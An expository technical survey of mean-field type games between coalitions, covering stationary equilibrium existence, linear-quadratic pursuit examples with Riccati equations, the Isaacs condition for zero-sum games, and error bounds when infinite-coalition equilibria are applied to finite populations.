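Existence theorems and error bounds for mean-field type games often assume Lipschitz continuity, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to a change in the distributions. This assumption alone doesn't guarantee a stationary equilibrium in a general stochastic game. Levy's deterministic game has no stationary equilibrium, although it has a compact state space, continuous payoffs and weakly continuous transitions. It also satisfies a Lipschitz condition if the distance between two sequences is $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of signs before they first differ. Dropping the first sign then at most doubles the distance, and payoffs depend only on the first sign.

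The proof for the corrected example with absolutely continuous transitions, however, requires an erratic parameter that can't be Lipschitz, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. The example therefore leaves open whether exact stationary equilibria exist when a game has both smoothing noise and Lipschitz payoffs.

Much of Levy's deterministic game can be reproduced in a mean-field type game, although it isn't one itself. Since an agent's transition probabilities may depend on the distributions, the share of a coalition at one of two sites can follow any continuous rule. The share can encode an infinite sequence of signs in its base-3 digits, with 2 for plus and 0 for minus. To drop the first sign, the rule multiplies the share by 3 and subtracts 2 if the sign was plus. This rule can be extended to a Lipschitz continuous function on all shares between 0 and 1.

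The players' choices are harder to translate. If one of Levy's players mixes evenly between L and R, the game ends with probability 1/2, and if it continues, the state doesn't reveal that the player mixed. When the agents of an infinite coalition split evenly, half of them can go on while the other half drop out, and all central players see the resulting distribution. Later policies can react to it, so the distributions can serve as memory, and one bit of memory is enough to restore an equilibrium in Levy's game. Having all agents follow the same coin flip would reproduce the original lottery, but the central player could still choose to split them. Levy's proof therefore doesn't show that games with infinite coalitions can lack a stationary equilibrium. The existence theorems that rely on noise don't cover these games without shared shocks.

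## For which continuous-time games has existence been proved?

Existence proofs in continuous time cover many games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, convex games under conditions such as a short horizon or bounded interaction, and zero-sum games that satisfy the Isaacs condition. Other theorems only characterise an equilibrium, showing that any solution of certain equations gives one without proving that a solution exists.

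### Motion that depends on its own distribution

In these games an agent's state $X_t$ is usually a number or a list of numbers, such as a position or a temperature. It follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dX_t=b(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the agent's action and $W$ is a Brownian motion. Over a short time $\Delta$, the state moves by about $b\Delta$ plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt\Delta$. In a McKean–Vlasov equation, $\mu_t$ is the distribution of $X_t$ itself, so one has to find the solution and its distribution together.

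For example, if $b=m_t-X_t$, where $m_t$ is the mean of $X_t$, every agent drifts towards the coalition's average position. This drift has mean zero, so the average stays constant, while the variance approaches $\sigma^2/2$.

A game between infinite coalitions has one such equation for each coalition, and each drift $b$ may depend on all the distributions. In another common version, several players control a single state.

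### A one-step chase

Linear dynamics and quadratic costs are the easiest case, and a single move is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose all agents of a coalition start at the same point, and two coalitions start a distance $d$ apart. The first moves by $a_1$ and the second by $a_2$, so they end up at a distance

$$D=d+a_1-a_2.$$

The first coalition wants to close the gap and minimizes $a_1^2+D^2$. The second wants to get away and minimizes $a_2^2-\theta D^2$, where $\theta$ measures how much it values distance relative to effort. If $D$ is the distance between the average positions, a central player gains nothing by moving its agents differently from one another, since that only raises the average squared move.

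Setting the derivative of each player's cost to zero gives $a_1=-D$ and $a_2=-\theta D$. Substituting these into the formula for $D$ gives $D=d-D+\theta D$, and therefore

$$D=\frac{d}{2-\theta}.$$

For $d=3$ and $\theta=1/2$, the final distance is 2, with $a_1=-2$ and $a_2=-1$. The pursuers move 2 towards the evaders, who retreat by 1.

The coefficient of $a_2^2$ in the second coalition's cost is $1-\theta$. If $\theta>1$, the cost falls without limit as $|a_2|$ grows, so the coalition has no best response and the game has no equilibrium. The formula for $D$ still gives a number when $\theta=1.5$, namely $D=6$, with $a_1=-6$ and $a_2=-9$. But against $a_1=-6$, the derivative of the second coalition's cost is zero at $a_2=-9$ because the cost reaches its maximum there. That maximum is 27, whereas the cost at $a_2=0$ is −13.5.

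At $\theta=1$ an equilibrium still exists, with $a_1=a_2=-d$. The second coalition is then indifferent among all its possible moves.

A common coin doesn't help when $\theta$ is above 1, because the second coalition still has no best response, but it does help if moves are limited. Suppose $d=3$ and nobody can move by more than 6. In equilibrium, the first coalition moves by −3, and the whole second coalition moves by −6 with probability 3/4 and by +6 with probability 1/4. The second coalition's average move is −3, so the first coalition's best response is $a_1=-3$. This move brings the first coalition to the second coalition's starting point, so −6 and +6 are equally good for the second coalition.

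### Riccati equations

Now let the chase last from time 0 to $T$, with speeds $u_1$ and $u_2$. The distance changes at the rate $u_1-u_2$. The first coalition minimizes $\int u_1^2\,dt+D_T^2$, and the second minimizes $\int u_2^2\,dt-\theta D_T^2$.

If policies don't react to the distance, a coalition that moves by $a$ minimizes its cost by keeping a constant speed, and that cost is $a^2/T$. With $T=1$, this is the one-step game. For any $T$, no equilibrium exists if $\theta T > 1$.

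If policies may react to the distance, one can look for an equilibrium with $u_1=-kD$ and $u_2=-hD$, where $k$ and $h$ change over time. They have to satisfy

$$k'=k^2-2kh,\qquad h'=2kh-h^2,\qquad k(T)=1,\quad h(T)=\theta.$$

These are Riccati equations, differential equations whose right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown functions. One solves them backwards from $T$. If the solution is finite all the way back to time 0, it gives an equilibrium, because the second coalition's cost is then

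$$\int_0^T u_2^2\,dt-\theta D_T^2=-h(0)\,d^2+\int_0^T (u_2+hD)^2\,dt.$$

The second coalition's cost is at least $-h(0)d^2$ for every control it chooses, with equality only when $u_2=-hD$. The same calculation works for the first coalition.

When a solution becomes infinite, there is no best response. If the pursuers didn't react at all, $k$ would be 0 in the equation for $h$, and the solution would be $h=\theta/(1-\theta(T-t))$. This becomes infinite at time $1/\theta$ before the end, which again gives the limit $\theta T=1$. When the pursuers do react, they speed up, which reduces the benefit of running away. Both functions then stay finite for every positive $\theta$ and every $T$, and the exact solution shows that neither exceeds $\tfrac{4}{27}(1+\theta)^3/\theta$.

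| $\theta$ | Final distance if policies don't react | Final distance if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | no equilibrium | 1.62 |

The table is for $d=3$ and $T=1$. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2016) compares open-loop and closed-loop equilibria for two players without a mean field. Open-loop equilibria exist if a system of forward-backward equations (explained below) has a solution, whereas closed-loop equilibria, in which policies react to the state, require a solution of coupled symmetric Riccati equations. The two kinds generally lead to different outcomes.

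### Splitting the mean from the deviations

With independent noise, the agents of a coalition no longer stay together. A cost can then depend on both their average position and their spread around it. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of the state $x$. A cost of $qx^2+\bar q\bar x^2$ has the average

$$q\operatorname{Var}(x)+(q+\bar q)\,\bar x^2.$$

Linear dynamics separate in the same way, so one set of Riccati equations describes deviations from the mean and another describes the mean.

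Duncan and Tembine (2018), in *Linear–Quadratic Mean-Field-Type Games*, use this to solve a game in which any finite number of players steer one state, subject to Brownian noise and random jumps. The drift is $ax+\bar a\bar x+\sum_j(b_ju_j+\bar b_j\bar u_j)$, where $u_j$ is player $j$'s action and $\bar u_j$ is its mean. Player $i$ pays for $x^2$, $\bar x^2$, $u_i^2$ and $\bar u_i^2$ with weights $q_i$, $\bar q_i$, $r_i$ and $\bar r_i$. Policies react to the state and its mean. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ for deviations satisfies

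$$\alpha_i'+2a\alpha_i-\frac{b_i^2}{r_i}\alpha_i^2-2\alpha_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{b_j^2}{r_j}\alpha_j+q_i=0.$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ for the mean satisfies the same equation with $a+\bar a$ in place of $a$, and likewise for the other parameters. The equilibrium policy is

$$u_i=-\frac{b_i}{r_i}\alpha_i(x-\bar x)-\frac{b_i+\bar b_i}{r_i+\bar r_i}\beta_i\bar x.$$

The noise appears in neither equation. More noise raises the players' costs but leaves their policies unchanged.

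Duncan and Tembine state that an equilibrium exists and is unique if the horizon is short enough and the coefficients in the Riccati equations are positive. In their one-dimensional game, an equilibrium exists for any finite horizon if the coefficients are bounded, the weights on the state are non-negative, and $r_i$ and $r_i+\bar r_i$ stay above some positive number. Going backwards in time, $\alpha_i$ can't fall below zero, because at zero $q_i$ can only increase it or leave it unchanged. The quadratic terms then all reduce $\alpha_i$, so it grows at most exponentially and stays finite. The same is true of $\beta_i$.

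The method of completing squares also works in some games that aren't linear-quadratic. *Semi-Explicit Solutions to some Non-Linear Non-Quadratic Mean-Field-Type Games* (Barreiro-Gomez, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) gives equilibria for examples with logarithmic or power payoffs and for several kinds of non-linear dynamics, but no general existence theorem.

### When every player has a best response but no equilibrium exists

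*Linear-Quadratic McKean-Vlasov Stochastic Differential Games* (Miller and Pham, 2018) allows a multidimensional state and random coefficients in the linear terms. The controls are open-loop, so a player's actions can depend on the noise so far but do not change if a rival deviates.

The assumptions are that the dynamics have bounded coefficients, that each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's control, and that the state cost remaining after completing the square is non-negative. These conditions apply separately to the mean and to deviations from it. Each player's Riccati equations then have unique solutions on every finite horizon, so every player has a best response to whatever the others do.

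An equilibrium also requires all the best responses to hold at once, which leads to a second Riccati system that combines the players. Its unknown matrices aren't square, and the equation for the mean also contains the solution for the deviations. Miller and Pham know of no general result for such systems, so their main theorem gives an equilibrium only if the combined system has a solution. When shocks are common to all players, they call the existence of a solution "a conjecture" to be verified in each example.

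The extra assumption is necessary, as a simple game shows. Two coalitions start at position 1, and each wants to end up twice as far out as the other. Coalition $i$ moves at speed $u_i$ and pays

$$\int_0^T u_i^2\,dt+\big(x_i(T)-2x_j(T)\big)^2.$$

Each cost is strictly convex in the player's own control, so each player always has exactly one best response. If policies don't react to the rival's position, the equilibrium condition is

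$$\frac{x_i(T)-1}{T}+x_i(T)-2x_j(T)=0.$$

For $T<1$, both coalitions end up at $1/(1-T)$, for example at 2 if $T=1/2$ and at 10 if $T=0.9$. At $T=1$ the two conditions become $2x_1-2x_2=1$ and $2x_2-2x_1=1$. The game then has no open-loop equilibrium, because each coalition's best response would have to exceed the other's by $1/2$, which is impossible.

Existence is also not guaranteed in mean-field games, in which individual agents deviate. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2014) gives numerical examples in which no equilibrium exists. For games between individual players, *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2025) shows by completing the square that an equilibrium exists, again on the condition that the associated Riccati equations have a solution.

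Miller and Pham also consider an infinite horizon with discounting. If all players are identical, the state is one-dimensional and no player controls the size of the noise, the combined system reduces to two quadratic equations, which they can check by hand. They also need a high enough discount rate and assume that a further infinite-horizon linear equation has a solution.

### The stochastic maximum principle

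When costs aren't quadratic, Riccati equations are usually no longer enough. The stochastic maximum principle uses an adjoint process $Y_t$ instead, the marginal cost of changing an agent's state slightly at time $t$. At each moment, the agent's action minimises

$$b(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha)\cdot Y_t+f(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha),$$

where $f$ is the current cost. The first term values the movement at its future cost.

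The state has a known starting value and evolves forwards. The adjoint process $Y$ has a known final value, which comes from the final cost, and is computed backwards. Each equation contains the other's solution, so they form a forward-backward system. When there is noise, the action at time $t$ can't depend on later shocks, so a third process adjusts $Y$ as new information arrives.

For a central player, the marginal cost includes the effect of one agent's movement on the rest of the coalition. In the coalition that starts at position 2, each agent has cost $a^2+m^2$, where $a$ is the agent's movement and $m$ is the final average. The marginal cost is $2m$, the marginal effect of an agent's position on the others' costs. Minimising $2ma+a^2$ over $a$ with $m$ fixed gives $a=-m$. Since $m=2+a$, it follows that $a=-1$, which is the coalition's optimum.

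Under the necessary version of the principle, an optimal control must satisfy the equations. A control can satisfy them without being optimal, as in the chase with $\theta=1.5$, where the first-order conditions hold at the evader's worst choice. The sufficient version adds convexity, which ensures that a solution of the equations is optimal. *Model Uncertainty Stochastic Mean-Field Control* (2016) proves both versions for zero-sum games of mean-field type. Its sufficient theorem starts from a given solution of the forward-backward equations, so it characterises an equilibrium without proving that one exists.

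### Existence for convex games

Fujii proves existence for populations whose members cooperate under a central planner. An earlier treatment of this game by Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière assumes that an equilibrium exists and derives conditions that it must satisfy. Fujii goes in the other direction and finds sufficient conditions:

- The drift and the size of the noise are linear, up to a constant, in the agent's state and its population's mean. The drift is also linear in the action, but the action doesn't affect the noise. The coefficients may depend continuously on the other population's distribution.
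- Costs grow at most quadratically and have Lipschitz continuous derivatives.
- Costs are jointly convex in the agent's state, its action and its own population's distribution, and strongly convex in the action.

Each planner knows the path of the other population's distribution in advance. Its control may depend on the shocks within its own population but doesn't change if the other planner deviates. Under these conditions, each planner's problem has exactly one solution for any given path of the other population's distribution.

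This defines a map from a pair of paths to a new pair, in which each planner's new path is the response to the other's old one. A fixed point of this map is an equilibrium in Fujii's sense. Fujii proves that one exists with Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to infinite dimensions. The theorem requires a continuous map that sends a closed convex set into a compact subset of itself. It doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique.

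The difficult step is to keep the paths within such a set, which Fujii does under any of three conditions. If the other population has only a bounded effect on the constant terms of the dynamics and on marginal costs at the origin, an equilibrium exists for every finite horizon. Without this bound, an equilibrium exists if the horizon is shorter than some positive number that depends only on the constants in the assumptions. For a given longer horizon, an equilibrium also exists if the forward and backward equations are weakly coupled, meaning that actions have little effect on the state compared with how strongly convex the costs are in those actions.

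The game in which each coalition wants to end up twice as far out as the other shows why a condition like this is needed. It satisfies all the convexity conditions and has an equilibrium for short horizons, but none at $T=1$. The rival's effect is unbounded because the target $2x_j$ can be arbitrarily large. If the target is instead the smaller of $2x_j$ and 100, there is an equilibrium at $T=1$ in which both coalitions end up at 50.5.

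Fujii's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The chase has an open-loop equilibrium when $T=1$ and $\theta=1/2$, but Fujii's theorems don't cover it for any positive $\theta$ because the evaders' final cost $-\theta D^2$ is concave in their position.

When one central player considers a deviation, Fujii's definition keeps the other population's distribution fixed, not its policy. As with the flows in the open-loop existence proof, this matters only if one population affects how the other moves. Fujii's fixed point may then not be a Nash equilibrium between the central players. For example, suppose the first population moves by $a$, which also moves the second population to $x=a$ if the second makes no effort. The first minimizes $(a-1)^2+2x$, and the second minimizes only its effort, so it makes none. With $x$ fixed, the first population's best choice is $a=1$. With the second population's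 policy fixed, $x$ changes with $a$, and the best choice is $a=0$.

### Zero-sum linear-quadratic games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is called a saddle point. The one-step chase is a zero-sum game in disguise. A player's best responses don't change if one multiplies its cost by a positive number or adds a term that only its rival controls. One can therefore let the first coalition minimise, and the second maximise, the same quantity,

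$$a_1^2+D^2-\frac{a_2^2}{\theta}.$$

For $d=3$ and $\theta=1/2$, this equals 6 at the equilibrium. For $\theta=1.5$, the lower value is 18, which the evaders get if they commit first and the pursuers respond. The upper value is infinite, because the evaders can raise the payoff without limit once the pursuers have committed.

*Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (2025) finds a similar threshold in continuous time. The opponent is a disturbance, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily the game penalises it, much as $1/\theta$ penalises the evaders' effort. If $\gamma$ is above a critical value, the Riccati equation has a unique solution and a closed-loop saddle point exists. Otherwise, the upper value is unbounded from some starting state.

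For open-loop controls, Sun, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Mean-Field Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, give one necessary and one sufficient condition for a saddle point. Under the sufficient condition, two Riccati equations have unique solutions that are regular enough for the method, and these solutions give the saddle point. If only the necessary condition holds, they construct a sequence of approximations that converges if and only if the game has a saddle point. The chase has a borderline case of this sort at $\theta=1$, where the evaders' cost is no longer strictly convex. As $\theta$ approaches 1 from below, the equilibria approach $a_1=a_2=-d$, which is also an equilibrium at $\theta=1$.

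*Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2014) shows that, in games without a mean field, the Riccati equation can have a solution that isn't regular enough for a closed-loop saddle point to exist.

### The Isaacs condition

For non-linear zero-sum games, most existence theorems rely on a condition named after Rufus Isaacs. Consider a short interval of time in which one player can see the other's current action before choosing its own. The Hamiltonian $H$ adds the rate at which the payoff accumulates to the rate at which the current actions change the expected future payoff. The advantage of moving second, per unit of time, is the difference between the two sides of

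$$\max_v\min_u H\;\le\;\min_u\max_v H,$$

where $u$ is the minimising player's action and $v$ the maximising player's. The Isaacs condition requires both sides to be equal in every situation. The order of moves then gives nobody an advantage that could accumulate over time.

Whether the two-site game satisfies the condition depends on how quickly the crowds can move. If the central players can redistribute their agents instantly and the evader receives $(p-q)^2$ per unit of time, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1/4, so the condition fails. Common randomisation at every instant would restore it, as in the one-shot game.

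Now suppose agents need time to travel, so that the central players control only the speeds at which $p$ and $q$ change. The current payoff depends on where the crowds already are, and each player's speed enters $H$ in a separate term. Neither player's best speed depends on the other's, so the Isaacs condition holds, even though the payoff is still convex in $p$. If the crowds start with the same distribution and are equally fast, the pursuer can copy the evader's distribution with a short delay. The difference between $p$ and $q$ never exceeds the speed multiplied by the delay. Since the delay can be arbitrarily short, the value of the game is 0. Tossing a coin does not help the evader here, because the pursuer sees which way the evaders are going before they have got far.

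Djehiche and Hamadène (2016), in *Optimal control and zero-sum stochastic differential game problems of mean-field type*, prove that a zero-sum game has a value and a saddle point under the Isaacs condition and further regularity assumptions. The controls may depend on the state's path so far. They change the probabilities of the possible paths, and the resulting distribution enters both the dynamics and the payoff.

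That distribution depends on everything the players have done so far, not just on their current actions, which makes the condition stricter than in an ordinary game. *Optimal control and zero-sum games for Markov chains of mean-field type* (2016) proves a similar theorem for states that jump between discrete values, and also requires the lower and upper versions of the final payoff to be equal. A final payoff of $(p-q)^2$ would not meet this requirement if the players had enough time to redistribute their crowds.

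### Equations for the lower and upper values

Cosso and Pham (2018), in *Zero-sum stochastic differential games of generalized McKean-Vlasov type*, allow the dynamics and payoffs to depend on the distributions of both states and controls. They prove a dynamic programming principle for open-loop controls, which lets one split the game at any time and treat the rest as a new game. They also show that the lower and upper values are each viscosity solutions of a differential equation on the space of distributions, meaning solutions that need not be differentiable everywhere.

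This characterises the two values without proving that they are equal. Under the Isaacs condition the two equations become the same, but proving equality also requires showing that this equation has only one solution. Both steps can be carried out in many games without a mean field. For example, *Infinite-Horizon Non-Autonomous Zero-Sum Stochastic Recursive Differential Games and HJBI Equations* (2026) proves uniqueness for bounded continuous solutions on an infinite horizon, and the Isaacs condition then gives the game a value.

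*Long-time behavior of first-order Hamilton-Jacobi equations in the Wasserstein space* (2026) studies how solutions of these equations on the space of distributions behave over long periods, and applies its results to the lower and upper values of zero-sum games. It first shows that the controls can be restricted to a bounded set, so that an existing dynamic programming principle applies.

*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) studies a game between a controller and an adversary who picks the distribution of a disturbance from a given set. It shows that the Isaacs condition holds if the set of distributions is convex, the drift is linear in the adversary's distribution, and the Hamiltonian is quasi-convex in the controller's action, all of which one can check directly. The Hamiltonian is quasi-convex, for example, if the running cost is convex in the controller's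 action and the drift is affine in it. The three conditions imply that the game has a value, and they resemble those of the fixed-point theorem for one-shot games.

In *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025), the distribution describes the players' shared uncertainty about the starting state, not a population. An earlier result shows that the game has a value under the Isaacs condition when there are finitely many possible starting states. Any starting distribution with a finite second moment is a limit of distributions on finitely many states, and the lower and upper values vary continuously with the distribution, so the two values are equal for it too.

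In *Robust mean field control* (2026), a central planner plays against "Nature". The maximum principle gives one forward-backward system for each player, and each system contains the other player's control. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that the game has exactly one saddle point, given by the unique solution of the combined system.

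## Does an equilibrium of the infinite game work for finite coalitions?

An equilibrium of the infinite game is an approximate equilibrium between large finite coalitions if rewards, transition probabilities and the equilibrium policies all change gradually with the distributions. The most that a central player can gain by deviating then shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the smallest coalition. If an equilibrium policy jumps as the distributions change, the gain may not shrink.

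### The approximation theorem

Shao and colleagues prove such a theorem for discounted games with finitely many states and actions. To measure the distance $d$ between two lists of distributions, they add up the absolute differences between the shares within each coalition and take the largest of these sums, which is at most 2. They make three assumptions:

- Rewards lie between $-C_r$ and $C_r$, and change by at most $L_r d$ when the distributions change by $d$.
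- For a given state and action, an agent's transition probabilities change by at most $L_p d$ in total.
- In any given state, the action probabilities that a policy prescribes change by at most $L_\pi d$ in total.

If $\gamma(1+L_\pi+L_p)<1$ as well, every Nash equilibrium of the infinite game is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with

$$\varepsilon = C\,\max_i \frac{|S^i|\sqrt{|A^i|}}{\sqrt{N_i}}.$$

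Here $|S^i|$ and $|A^i|$ are the numbers of states and actions in coalition $i$, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the constants above but not on the number of agents. With 25 states, 5 actions and 10,000 agents in each coalition, $\varepsilon$ is about $0.56\,C$, and four times as many agents would halve it.

The theorem assumes that the infinite game has an equilibrium and does not supply one. The two-site game meets the conditions on rewards and transitions, but it has no equilibrium without a common coin, and neither do its finite versions with two or more evaders. The existence theorem for open-loop policies fills this gap for some games. It requires transitions that depend only on an agent's own state and action, so $L_p=0$, and open-loop policies don't react to the distributions, so $L_\pi=0$. The condition then reduces to $\gamma<1$. (Open-loop policies may depend on the date, which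 makes no difference to the proof.)

### How the error builds up

The proof tracks the gap between the finite coalitions' distributions and those of the infinite game. The $N_i$ agents of coalition $i$ draw their initial states independently from the same distribution on $S^i$, so the expected initial gap is at most $\sqrt{|S^i|/N_i}$, or 0.05 with 25 states and 10,000 agents.

In each later period, the old gap carries over. It also grows, because agents choose their actions and move according to slightly different distributions than in the infinite game. Finally, the agents draw new random actions, which adds a new sampling error. If $\delta$ is the largest value of $|S^i|\sqrt{|A^i|}/\sqrt{N_i}$ and $D_t$ is the expected gap in period $t$, then

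$$D_{t+1}\le K D_t+\delta,\qquad K=1+L_\pi+L_p.$$

The proof treats the next distribution as certain once the agents have chosen their actions, although their moves are random too. Including this randomness changes only the constant.

The gap affects payoffs by changing both the share of agents in each state and the distributions on which each agent's reward depends. The error in period $t$'s reward is therefore at most a constant times $D_t+\delta$. Each period, the gap can grow by a factor of $K$, while discounting multiplies its weight by $\gamma$, so the discounted sum of these errors stays finite if $\gamma K<1$. Hence the finite and infinite payoffs of any profile that meets the assumptions differ by at most $C\delta/2$.

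Suppose central player $i$ deviates in the finite game. Its payoff is at most $C\delta/2$ higher than the same deviation would give it in the infinite game, where no deviation gives a higher payoff than the equilibrium policy. The equilibrium policy's payoff in the finite game is at most $C\delta/2$ lower than in the infinite game. Player $i$ therefore gains at most $C\delta$ by deviating.

### How demanding are the conditions?

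With $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem requires $L_\pi+L_p$ to be below $1/0.9-1\approx0.11$. Suppose each agent in a pursuing coalition can go to site A or site B. If all the evaders move from one site to the other, which is the largest possible change, the probability that a pursuer goes to A changes by at most 11 percentage points. The theorem therefore excludes policies that respond strongly to a rival's position.

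The condition can fail because of the transitions alone. In the two-node network of Guan and colleagues, where Blue agents move more easily when they outnumber Red agents, $L_p$ is 1/2. The theorem would apply to a discounted version of this example only for $\gamma$ below 2/3, even if no policy reacted to the distributions.

The constant can also be large. For $\gamma=0.9$, $C_r=L_r=1$ and $L_\pi+L_p$ close to zero, the proof gives $C\approx420$. With 25 states, 5 actions and 10,000 agents in each coalition, the bound is about 235. But total discounted rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no deviation can gain more than 20. The bound falls below 20 only when each coalition has about 1.4 million agents. If $L_p=0.1$ and $L_\pi=0$, the constant rises to about 4,000.

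These numbers show how loose the bound is, not how much a central player could actually gain. The condition $\gamma K<1$ isn't necessary for convergence either. The estimate of the gap can grow without limit, but the gap itself never exceeds 2. For any fixed number of periods it vanishes as the coalitions grow, and discounting makes everything after those periods unimportant. If $\gamma K>1$, the same argument gives an error of order

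$$N^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2\ln K}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=1.5$, $\beta$ is only 0.13, so it takes about 200 times as many agents to halve the bound.

### Does the deviating policy have to be Lipschitz?

The proof compares payoffs in the finite and infinite games for both the equilibrium and the deviation, so it uses the bound $L_\pi$ for the deviating policy too. Read literally, the theorem covers only deviations that react to the distributions as gradually as the equilibrium does, whereas the definition of equilibrium allows deviations to any policy.

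A different argument removes this restriction. Let $V^i(\mu)$ be the most that central player $i$ can get in the infinite game from $\mu$ onwards if the others keep their equilibrium policies. In the finite game, the player chooses a decision rule after seeing the current distributions, and the expected reward for this period is exactly the same as in the infinite game. The next distributions differ only by sampling errors, of order $\sqrt{|S^i|/N_i}$ for each coalition. If $V^i$ is Lipschitz, the errors in each period raise or lower what the player can get by an amount of the same order, whatever decision rule it uses and however abruptly its policy jumps.

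$V^i$ is Lipschitz if $\gamma K<1$. For any fixed sequence of decision rules by player $i$, the total is Lipschitz in the starting distributions because the rivals' policies are, and taking the best sequence preserves the Lipschitz property. So only the equilibrium policies need to satisfy the bound $L_\pi$. The argument also replaces the factor $|S^i|\sqrt{|A^i|}$ with $\sqrt{|S^i|}$, which reduces 0.56 to 0.05 in the example, though the constant may also change.

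### What goes wrong when the equilibrium policy jumps

An equilibrium of the infinite game works for finite coalitions only if its policies vary gradually, or at least don't jump in a harmful way. In the earlier game with payoffs $p-s$ to coalition 1 and $(2s-1)p$ to coalition 2, coalition 2 sees the share $s$ of coalition 1's agents at A before choosing its own share $p$. In the only equilibrium from every start, coalition 1 chooses exactly $s=1/2$ and coalition 2 sends everybody to A, though it would send nobody for any smaller $s$.

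Now let coalition 1 have finitely many agents, each of whom goes to A with probability 1/2. Almost half the time, fewer than half of them arrive at A, and coalition 2 stays away. Coalition 1 can make this less likely by raising the probability slightly above 1/2.

| Agents in coalition 1 | Payoff when aiming for 50% | Best target | Payoff at that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 60% | 0.38 |
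| 10,000 | 0.004 | 51.5% | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 50.2% | 0.498 |
| infinitely many | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

The gain from deviating increases toward 1/2 as the coalition grows, even though rewards and transitions are smooth, so the infinite game's equilibrium is a worse approximation for a million agents than for a hundred.

In the two-site game in which the pursuers move first, the evaders' equilibrium rule also jumps, at $q=1/2$, but this jump does no harm because the pursuing central player loses almost the same amount on either side of it. In fact, the limit policies are an exact equilibrium for any finite number of pursuers, since aiming for an even split still minimises their expected loss. With 100 pursuers, the evader's expected payoff is 0.292 instead of 0.25, because it can exploit any imbalance that occurs.

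### Bounds over finitely many periods

Subramanian and colleagues place the continuity condition on costs instead of policies. If the infinite game has a mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium with Lipschitz costs, as they assume, that equilibrium is an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium of the finite game, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. (A sentence before the theorem gives the order as $1/N$, but the theorem and its proof give $1/\sqrt N$.) This assumption excludes the harmful jump but allows the harmless one in the two-site game.

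Their proof resembles the argument with $V^i$. It fixes the other teams' strategies and compares one team's problem in the two games. The expected cost of a period is the same in both games, and the next distributions differ by order $1/\sqrt N$. Multiplying this difference by the Lipschitz constant of the remaining cost and summing over the periods gives the bound. The bound requires no condition like $\gamma K<1$ because the number of periods is finite.

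Guan and colleagues assume only that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. In their zero-sum games, the lower and upper values are then Lipschitz too, even if the optimal policies are discontinuous. The strategy that secures the lower value of the infinite game guarantees a finite Blue team within order $1/\sqrt N$ of what its best strategy would, even if each Red agent follows a different policy.

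If the infinite game's lower and upper values agree, combining Blue's guarantee with the corresponding one for Red gives an approximate equilibrium, which neither guarantee gives alone. Each team secures the value up to an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so neither can gain more than an amount of that order by deviating, even if teammates do different things.

| | Game | What must be Lipschitz | Deviations within a coalition |
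|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | discounted, any number of coalitions | rewards, transitions, policies | shared policies |
| Subramanian and colleagues | finitely many periods, any number of coalitions | each team's remaining cost | shared policies |
| Guan and colleagues | finitely many periods, zero-sum | rewards, transitions | any policies, with independent randomisation |

The constants can be large even when the number of periods is finite. In Guan and colleagues' formula, the Lipschitz constant of the value more than doubles with each additional period. With ten moves it is 2,047 times that of the reward, even if agents' transitions don't depend on the distributions. In that case a direct calculation gives a factor of only 11, because both teams can repeat the same decision rules from a slightly different start without the difference growing.

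Guan and colleagues also test their result on a game in which Blue wants a share of $1/\sqrt2$, about 71%, of its agents at node 1. The further Blue is from this target, the more easily Red's agents can cross to the node they want to reach. An infinite Blue team hits the target exactly and stops every Red agent from crossing. If three Blue agents follow the same policy, a Red agent crosses with probability 0.518. If two of them are told to stay at node 1 and the third to leave, the probability is 0.016. For large teams, the disadvantage of the shared policy is about $2.1/N$, because the crossing probability depends on the squared distance from the target. The disadvantage therefore shrinks faster than the theorem guarantees.

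For continuous time, Fujii proves that his mean-field solutions are approximate equilibria between finite populations, and estimates the error for each population size. Cooperative populations need stricter conditions than selfish agents do, because the effect of a policy that a whole population adopts doesn't disappear as the population grows. Some restriction is unavoidable. In the earlier example where the first population also moves the second, the first population's cost is 2 at Fujii's fixed point but would be 1 if it didn't move, and adding agents doesn't remove this gain.

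His estimate relies on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks slowly in high dimensions as the number of agents $N$ grows. For a typical continuous distribution of states with $k>4$ components, it falls like $N^{-1/k}$, so halving it with ten components takes about a thousand times as many agents.

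### When the reward itself is discontinuous

Guan and colleagues use an example to explain why they need continuous rewards. A team receives a reward of 1 if exactly $1/\sqrt3$ of its agents are at node 1, and 0 otherwise. An infinite team can achieve this share, so the value of the infinite game is 1. The share of a finite team's agents at node 1 is always rational, and $1/\sqrt3$ is irrational, so the value is 0 for every finite team, however large.

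Only the theorem's comparison of values fails here, although they conclude that the theorem itself no longer holds. Every policy gives a finite team a value of 0, so the infinite team's policy is still optimal, though trivially.

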